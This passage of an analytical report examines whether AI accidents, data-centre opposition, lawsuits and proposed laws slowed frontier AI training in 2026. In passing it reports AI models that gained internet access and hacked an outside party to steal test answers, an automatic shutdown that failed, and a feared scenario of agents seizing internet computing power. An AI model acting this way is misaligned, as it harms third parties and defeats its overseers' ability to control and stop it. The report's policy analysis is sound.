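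The measure has problems. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models clearly improved a lot in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so OpenAI isn't the only developer still making progress in pretraining.

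Broader tests of ability avoid the blind spot about reinforcement learning, but they are too imprecise to detect a delay of a few weeks. After the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the best score on an index of many benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI rose by about 14 points a year. A delay of 20 days would therefore lower the best score by about 0.8 points, but Epoch AI's margins of error for single models in that period were roughly three to five points wide. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

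All of this makes a large slowdown very unlikely. OpenAI was probably delayed by a few weeks, given what it stopped. Whether the frontier lost any time depends on OpenAI's rivals, because a pause by a company that isn't in the lead delays the frontier only if that company was about to overtake the leader. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's best public model above OpenAI's. OpenAI's unreleased models may have been ahead, but outsiders can't easily check.

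A pause of a given length may now hold back more progress than it used to, though. At the new rate, OpenAI's pretraining improves as much in 20 days as it used to in nearly five months. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic is progressing more than twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Researchers who rely this heavily on AI also lose more when they can't use it. OpenAI's July and September stops both restricted how its own staff could run its best models, so they may have slowed research unrelated to the accident.

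### Did OpenAI's rivals gain?

If customers punished OpenAI, its rivals should have grown faster after July. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which was growing much faster than OpenAI by the autumn. But it had been doing so before the hack. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, wrote in May that Anthropic had already caught up with OpenAI in revenue. The second-quarter figures, which cover the three months before the hack, show how far ahead it had moved:

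| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | Not given |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | More than $11.5 billion |

By the end of July, Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion. Some customers may have switched to it because of the hack in late July, but the company was growing so fast that it would have reported a record month anyway.

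Anthropic's models had also been improving faster. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separated Epoch AI's index by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before these changes, so it then caught up and took the lead. The data are sparse, and nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later, is disputed. But Anthropic's speedup also came more than six months before the hack.

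OpenAI's customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. In September, two months after the scandal, so many people were using Astra that the company ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, Siddiqui reports. Any boycott was small, although OpenAI might have had even more customers without it.

Customers who did want a safer developer had few alternatives, because Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed hacks. Research on air crashes would predict this when rivals resemble the company that failed. The lack of alternatives also helps explain why the response consisted of calls for the whole industry to slow down and a bill in Congress to require an "AI Kill Switch", rather than a rush to one careful company.

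Blame for the incidents spread across the industry, but OpenAI lost most of the training time. Neither Anthropic nor Meta is known to have stopped training that summer because of its own incident, and Anthropic's delay in November had other stated reasons. Altman said that OpenAI would act "unilaterally" until the industry agreed on shared standards.

### Could a safety pause hide other problems?

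A developer whose training run is going badly has a reason to call the interruption a safety pause, which sounds responsible and implies that its models are almost too powerful to handle. 刘 reports that some commenters online suspected marketing when OpenAI announced its August pause. Others pointed to recent departures of managers and wondered whether other laboratories would start using safety as an excuse for disappointing runs. Investors were already unhappy that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, and OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter.

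A shortage of chips may also have motivated the pause. Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with staff in the same week that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up less by pausing training, because it can use some of the freed chips to serve them. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

Several facts count against the suspicion. OpenAI's pretraining was going unusually well, according to its own figures, and it launched a highly capable model within weeks of the August pause. The security problem was also real. In October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI also announced that its automatic shutdown had failed, which a company seeking flattering publicity would be unlikely to do.

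In September, OpenAI decided not to continue training the model that had gained internet access, and planned a new run with better alignment. This decision is more ambiguous, because a developer would do this if it thought the model had learned bad habits or if the run was disappointing for some other reason. Both could be true, since a model that cheats on its tasks is unsafe and also less useful.

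Published loss figures would make one kind of deception harder, because outsiders could see whether pretraining had stalled before a company announced a pause. They wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning had stalled, which is the stage OpenAI paused in August. Independent evaluators would need access to the company's training records to check that. Until they have it, the 20 days are best treated as an upper limit on the training time lost to the accidents alone during the two dated pauses.

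### A near miss that stopped nothing

A more dangerous AI failure than the Hugging Face hack occurred in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but the report was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and quotes one source as saying the episode "almost started a war". CNN had four sources for the plan to intercept the ship, according to *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (Slashdot, 2026).

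There is no sign that this error stopped any developer's training, or even the military's use of chatbots. But OpenAI halted research within days of a hack in which its models were trying to steal the answers to a test. The possible harm can't explain the difference, because a clash between two nuclear powers would have been far worse.

Secrecy probably explains part of it. The public heard about the ship only in September, from unnamed sources, months after the danger had passed. Blame could also be spread widely, because a chatbot made the mistake but people used it for intelligence work, passed on the result and planned an operation. The natural remedy is to check such reports before acting on them, which requires no change to how developers train models.

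OpenAI's failures happened inside its own research, where the people who discovered the problem could also switch off the computers. The military had no training run to halt, and a developer whose chatbot a customer has misused can easily blame the customer. Accidents among customers are likely to become more common as more organisations rely on AI. They could kill many people without interrupting frontier training, unless a government holds the developer responsible.

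## Opposition to data centres and its effect on computing capacity

People who live near a planned data centre can hold up AI development even if there has been no AI accident. Developers train and run their models in data centres, and in the United States a town or county usually has to approve one before construction starts. In 2026 many local officials refused. If their refusals leave developers short of computing power, AI progress could slow in a way that more safety work wouldn't have prevented.

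### What the bans cover

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to pause new large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state's environmental department from issuing certain permits to any data centre that could use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until another agency has studied the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline.

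Under the order, developers can still get local permits, and projects whose state applications were already complete can go ahead, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. Sites used mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing are exempt. The state legislature had passed a broader bill on 4 June, covering data centres of 20 megawatts or more, as Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains.

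It is hard to estimate how much computing power will be lost to New York's pause. Requests to connect data centres to the state's grid totalled nearly 12 gigawatts in May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). That is more than the 10.9 gigawatts that the property company CBRE counts in all the primary American data centre markets, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Most of New York's projects would therefore probably have failed or gone elsewhere even without the order.

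Many towns and counties have passed their own moratoriums. These four examples come from *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026), a newsletter that tracks local opposition.

| Place | Adopted in 2026 | Length | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | One year | Google had proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring town |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18 months | Officials wanted time to write land-use and environmental rules |
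| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | Six months | Neighbouring communities had been approached about data centres |
| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Through 2031 | The local water supply is limited |

Data Center Watch calls all four moratoriums pre-emptive because officials acted before a developer had proposed a specific project in the area. Such a ban rules out a possible site but doesn't remove any computing power that a company had already planned, so counting moratoriums exaggerates their immediate effect.

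Statewide restrictions could matter more than local ones, since a developer can't avoid them by moving to the next county. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year. By early August the governor of Texas had ordered an audit and a statewide pause on grid connections.

### Blocked, delayed or moved

Data Center Watch also publishes the most widely quoted counts of disrupted projects. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) called the first quarter of the year the worst on record. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the second-quarter total was much lower. It was also below Data Center Watch's (2025) figure for the same months a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a separate count for the third quarter by the firm Relae.

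| Period | Who counted | Projects | Value | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | – | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July–September 2026 | Relae, in McLaren | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

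Data Center Watch's headline totals combine delayed projects with abandoned ones, although a delay might set a developer back six months while giving up means losing the site. Relae counted only projects that community opposition had stopped, and found 16, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ended four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. If the two firms cover roughly the same projects, most of those in Data Center Watch's totals were probably delayed rather than abandoned.

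The firms may not cover the same projects, though. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) puts Relae's total since 2024 at $271 million, which must be a mistake for $271 billion, since a single quarter came to $64 billion. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026), published in early October, gives almost as large a total for 2026 alone. The two totals can't both be right unless the firms define a cancellation differently.

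The dollar figures are also easy to misread. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects American investment in AI to reach about $600 billion this year. Relae's $64 billion equals more than two-fifths of one quarter's investment at that rate, but developers would have spread it over several years.

To know how much opposition has reduced computing power, we would need to know how many blocked projects moved elsewhere, but nobody seems to have published that number. Developers can clearly shift between regions, since CBRE found that Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia in construction, though this may be unrelated to opposition. Some projects go ahead where they were planned despite opposition. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began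 weeks after residents voted against it. Under a national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats urged in November, developers could move projects only to other countries.

### When the missing capacity would show

A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If a county refuses a project that was ready to break ground in March 2026, it blocks computers that would have started work between March and September 2027, and a developer would then have needed more time to train a model on them. Sites blocked in 2026 therefore can't have much effect on the models released that year. Similarly, the number of American nuclear reactors kept rising for years after utilities had stopped ordering them.

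So far, data centre construction has continued at record levels. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* acknowledges the cancellations and moratoriums but calls them "not the whole story", and CBRE's figures for the first half of 2026 also show record construction. Bousquin (2026), in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*, reports that the largest technology companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects in October despite state restrictions.

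Many data centres are opening late, however. Developers planned to complete 140 projects in 2026, with a total demand of 16 gigawatts. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in February the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of them to be delayed. Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as opposition, and thought that developers might never build some of the projects. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites a similar estimate from another firm and also gives trouble getting electricity as a big reason. Because of these shortages, ending opposition to data centres would remove only part of the delay.

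*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Local opposition is unlikely to explain the slowdown, which began well before the surge in campaigns against data centres. But the estimate couldn't yet show much effect from sites blocked in 2026, because its data end in mid-2026 and companies can buy chips before they have buildings to put them in.

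Rapid growth limits how much time a blocked site can cost. Let *b* be the share of new capacity that opposition blocks, and *m* the share of the blocked capacity that developers build elsewhere without delay. If new capacity doubles every nine months, it reaches any given level later by

delay = 9 × log₂(1 / (1 − *b*(1 − *m*))) months.

| Share of new capacity blocked | Delay if none moves | Delay if half moves | Delay if three-quarters moves |
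|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 20% | 2.9 months | 1.4 months | 0.7 months |
| 50% | 9.0 months | 3.7 months | 1.7 months |

These shares are invented, and the formula assumes that buildings limit the supply of computing capacity. If chips are scarcer than buildings, blocking a building doesn't reduce capacity, because the chips go into another one. Buildings seem scarce at the moment. CBRE found that only 1.4% of the space in the main American markets was vacant, so a developer that loses a site can't easily rent a replacement.

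Even a serious shortage of computing capacity might not slow research much at first. A developer can reserve its computers for training and turn customers away, much as OpenAI did in September when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. Adoption would slow before improvement in the best models did. A developer can't do this forever, because it needs paying customers to fund the training.

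### Electricity bills, water and jobs

Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists the reasons given in New York's order: the reliability of the electricity supply, rising bills, the limits of the grid, freshwater use and wider environmental harm. These are objections to a large industrial building, and they would apply equally if its computers were not used for AI.

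Residents say much the same. One of them, Lorraine McAvoy, told local media that when a developer needs new infrastructure, the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility", as Fortune (2026) reports. The 17 data centre measures that advanced towards local and state ballots in 2026 covered issues such as zoning, noise, water and energy use, and voters' right to approve new projects.

Denning lists fear for jobs among the reasons for the opposition, alongside bills, land and water, and so do VandeHei and Allen. Unlike the other concerns, this one is about what AI does rather than where its computers are. A developer can pay for its own power lines or use a cooling system that needs less water, but it can't honestly promise that its models won't replace anyone.

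OpenAI and Meta have tried to win over local communities without offering more safety testing. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told VandeHei and Allen that the industry has to "answer the mail on issues like electricity and water". Meta announced a $1 billion fund whose planned beneficiaries include teachers, police and fire departments.

The timing also makes accidents an unlikely cause. Fortune reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March, which was before Anthropic announced Mythos and months before the Hugging Face hack. The number then reached only 843 in the second quarter, according to TechSpot. New York's legislature passed its bill in June, also before the hack.

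Polls point the same way, though they are less reliable than they look. An Ipsos survey in late 2025 found that nearly half of Americans were opposed, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. By June 2026, Denning reports, more than 70% were against data centre construction in their area. In August, after the hack, TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gave a lower figure. Opposition may not have fallen, since different wording or a "not sure" option can change poll results considerably. But the August figure would be surprising if the hack had turned many people against data centres.

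People may have become more worried about AI without becoming more concerned about data centres. AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), came after the summer's incidents, but showing that they caused this opinion would require a poll that asked the same question before July. Someone can also think AI is developing too fast and still welcome a data centre that pays local taxes.

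Accidents might have more influence on a national moratorium than on a state one. A member of Congress whose district has no data centres has little reason to care about another state's water, but might vote for a moratorium after an AI disaster. No such disaster has happened yet, and complaints about bills and water were enough to produce New York's pause.

### The midterm elections and the fall in AI shares

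In August, VandeHei and Allen described a chain of events that Republicans and AI executives feared. Voters would revolt against data centres, Democrats would compete to restrict them, and Republicans would stop defending them. Fewer new data centres would leave AI developers short of computing power, and investors would then begin to question the enormous sums they had put into AI.

Data centres had already become an issue in state politics. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had boasted in 2025 about Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion in the state. In August 2026, facing a Republican opponent who wanted to halt data centre development, he signed an order imposing strict new requirements on developers. In Wisconsin, a Republican candidate for governor who was close to President Trump ran advertisements attacking his opponent for being too friendly to data centres. Before the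 midterms, however, Data Center Watch found little evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

Investors did lose confidence that autumn. On 5 November, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports that investors were worried about whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction, how companies would finance their AI spending, and whether that spending would pay off.

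Politics doesn't explain the whole fall. The Nasdaq ended that day about 12% below its October record, so it must already have been about 7% below the record the day before. Investors may have expected the Democrats to win and sold early, but the other two worries would have existed whoever won. Six of the largest technology companies had committed to nearly $1.5 trillion of purchases, much of it tied to AI, and roughly another $1.5 trillion in leases, and even the richest were borrowing to pay for it. Commitments that large made them vulnerable to any doubt about AI's future revenue.

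Restrictions on building data centres wouldn't necessarily lower every AI company's share price. Chipmakers would lose orders if their customers had nowhere to put the chips. But a company that already owns data centres could charge more for their use if its rivals couldn't build new ones. Investors might then value it more highly, as they did Airbus when Boeing had to limit production.

Lower share prices could eventually reduce the supply of computing power by making it more expensive to raise money. The effect would probably be slow, because companies can't easily back out of purchases and leases they have already agreed to. It would also vary between companies, since one that pays for data centres out of its profits can ignore a bad month on the stock market more easily than one that has to borrow. Anthropic still raised a record sum from investors that November.

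## Whether lawsuits, laws and moratoria reach the training of new models

New York's pause on large data centres may eventually leave developers with less computing power, but AI accidents did little to cause it. When people do respond to an accident or a scandal, they mostly try to change a product or keep a model off the market. This can cost a developer a lot of money without delaying its next model.

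| Response | What it reaches | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over suicides | Product features and the developer's money | Families and states filed new cases in October |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | California's in force, the others start in January |
| The June order against Fable and Mythos | Release, and use by foreign staff | Lifted on 30 June |
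| AI Kill Switch Act | Models that get out of control | Not passed |
| Amodei's November plan | Training, internal use and release | A proposal |
| OpenAI's own pauses | Training | The dated pauses are over |
| New York's data centre pause | Computing power | In force |

Of these, only OpenAI's voluntary pauses are known to have stopped frontier training.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. In November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. The court hadn't decided the case by the end of 2025.

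The Raines asked for damages and for changes to ChatGPT, such as age checks and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. About a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. These changes presumably left some engineers with less time for other work, but none required OpenAI to delay a training run.

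In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families for undisclosed sums. Losing its teenage users was a large change for a chatbot company, but it had little effect on frontier AI because Character.AI had already stopped training its own large models from scratch.

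Many more cases have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated cases. Private plaintiffs filed five more cases around the same time. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs.

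Lawsuit payments would have to be very large to slow OpenAI's research. At its revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026, the company takes in $10 million in a little over three hours. A thousand payments of that size would cost it about four and a half months' revenue, which would hurt a company that is already losing money. But courts take years to decide cases, and a developer can settle the strongest ones early.

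Most of these claims are also about what a released product did to its users. A developer can reduce the risk of such claims by changing the product or restricting who uses it, while continuing to train new models. The Hugging Face hack is different because OpenAI's models harmed an outsider during a test. If victims of such hacks sued successfully, developers would have a financial reason to make research itself safer.

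Courts and regulators can act against a model more directly if its developer obtained the training data unlawfully. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' pictures. Deleting a frontier model could waste months of training. But in Anthropic's largest known dispute over data, the company kept its models. It agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy its pirated copies. At its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in that much in less than 12 days.

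The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. According to Axios, Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The investigation might eventually affect training, but so far the FTC has asked for information and hasn't announced any penalty.

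### What insurers won't cover

An ordinary company buys insurance against lawsuits, and the insurer may ask for precautions in return. In 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. They worry mainly that thousands of customers may rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and rarely much more. If they all come from one fault in one model, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion at once.

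The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance against AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. A developer that sets aside $5 billion for future lawsuits can't spend that money on chips, so a lack of insurance could slow research even if no court orders a halt. But OpenAI and Anthropic have raised far more than $5 billion from investors, who evidently don't insist on full insurance.

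Insurance exclusions may slow the adoption of AI more than the training of new models. A hospital or an accounting firm that can't insure against a chatbot's mistakes has a good reason to wait before using one, but the developer could keep improving its models in the meantime.

Liability also gives developers too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once the damages are large enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs its shareholders nothing more. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and doesn't think that obeying the new rules should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own.

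### State laws and the Kill Switch bill

Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and requires a published framework and incident reports within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.
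- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

None of these laws lets an official stop a training run because a model looks dangerous. The fines are also tiny for a company like OpenAI, which earns $1 million in about 20 minutes. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. California came closer to regulating training in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from starting to train a model until they had a way to shut it down, but the governor vetoed it.

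SB 53 can still affect training indirectly, because it allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, so OpenAI could break the law by ignoring them. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Amodei supported the state disclosure laws, but argued in June 2026 that AI was advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

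US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". That term means that a model has taken a risky action its developer didn't intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

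The Hugging Face hack might well have met that definition, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so the bill could reach a model still in development. But the department would shut down a model that had already misbehaved, and the developer might be free to keep training others.

The bill hasn't become law. In September, senators also had proposals for another kill switch, a safety law and a ban on superintelligence, but none had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By late November, House Democrats had chosen Lieu as their new caucus chair. He wanted Congress to pass his bill before the newly elected members take office in January (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*).

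### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest appeal from inside the industry. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that models could then improve faster than people could learn to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing this down. The letter doesn't mention an accident, though a caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked it to the hack. The hack may have persuaded some people to sign, but the stated concern would have existed without it.

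In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Days later, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed him within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

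Amodei gave two reasons for that call, the Hugging Face hack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The hack did minimal damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't want to halt training.

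In June, before the summer's accidents, Amodei proposed letting the government block releases. His November plan would also let officials block training and internal use, and would require developers to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model. The change suggests that the summer's events influenced what he was willing to accept, although the hack and the acceleration of AI research came too close together to separate their effects.

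Under the plan, developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would usually delay research by much less than the full wait, because staff could keep using the previous model. A 75-day wait would delay research by about 12 days if the new model made research 20% faster, and by about 37 days if it doubled the speed. The rule would therefore slow developers most when AI was doing the most to speed up its own development.

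Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would cause a delay of about two days in the first case and a week in the second. The company can use a new model for safety work during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published a separate proposal on the same day as Amodei's, and neither proposal is law. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to adjust the limits as safeguards improve.

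### Objections from the White House and customers

*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that President Trump could lose votes by dismissing the September call as a hoax that would help only China. It cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. However, Amodei writes that a later White House accord recommended something similar to his proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

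David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford large compliance teams, and a rule that slowed a fast-improving challenger would protect their lead. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small ones, but a challenger would start to face the costs just as it caught up. A company can benefit from a rule that also makes people safer, so the objection doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

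Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to offer customers less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company formed from Musk's SpaceX and xAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement, and most of their companies kept releasing models that autumn. The lawsuit could still discourage them from discussing an actual agreement to slow down.

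Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring everyone to slow down would remove the need for an agreement between companies.

### When a regulator stopped gene therapy trials

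Medical regulators already have the power that Amodei wants the government to have over AI. American researchers can't test a new treatment on people without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency can stop a trial at any time. Gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or changing genes, shows what can happen when a regulator uses that power after an accident.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disease, which he controlled with diet and medicine. In 1999 he volunteered for an early trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was unlikely to help him but might help others. Doctors gave him a working gene carried by a modified virus. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests.

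In January 2000, the FDA stopped every human trial run by the university's gene therapy institute, and the university soon barred the institute from ever running another. Investigators found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules and hadn't properly reported earlier side effects. When the National Institutes of Health asked other researchers about similar viruses, it received reports of 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported on time. Incident reporting laws for AI could fail in the same way if nobody checks that developers obey them.

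Three years later, in January 2003, the FDA halted a wider group of trials, the 27 American ones that used a particular type of virus in blood stem cells. A French trial had used the same technique to treat children born without a working immune system, and two of them had developed a disease like leukaemia. The FDA eased the halt that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, after advisers had discussed how some trials could continue safely. The slowdown was industry-wide, since most of the researchers it affected had harmed nobody, but it lasted only about three months and applied to one technique.

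Researchers worldwide won approval for roughly 115 new gene therapy trials in 1999 and 85 in 2003, a fall of about a quarter, according to the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s database. The number was close to its old level again by the middle of the decade. These figures don't support the claim in *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* that these cases basically halted the development of gene therapies until a recent revival. *Gene therapies development* also attributes the drops to reports of harm, and finds a marked rise from 2012 to 2015.

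Funding may have suffered more than trials did, since trials can continue while investors stay away. The damage to funding is harder to measure, partly because biotechnology shares in general collapsed in 2000. *Gene therapies development* suggests that investors became enthusiastic again after European regulators approved a gene therapy in 2012. If so, the field waited more than a decade for investment to recover. But the treatments had also worked poorly, so investors might have left even if nobody had died.

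The accidents also changed what scientists worked on. James Wilson, who had led the institute, turned to finding safer viruses. His team discovered one that was later used to carry the gene in an approved treatment for a fatal muscle disease. The FDA had stopped trials on people but not other research. A regulator could similarly stop a developer from training its largest models while allowing small experiments and safety research.

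A gene therapy can't advance far without human trials, and companies can't sell it without approval, so the FDA controls both the research and the money it might earn. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, needs no such approval to train a model. To stop training after an accident, a government would first have to pass a law or stretch an existing power, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable and Mythos.

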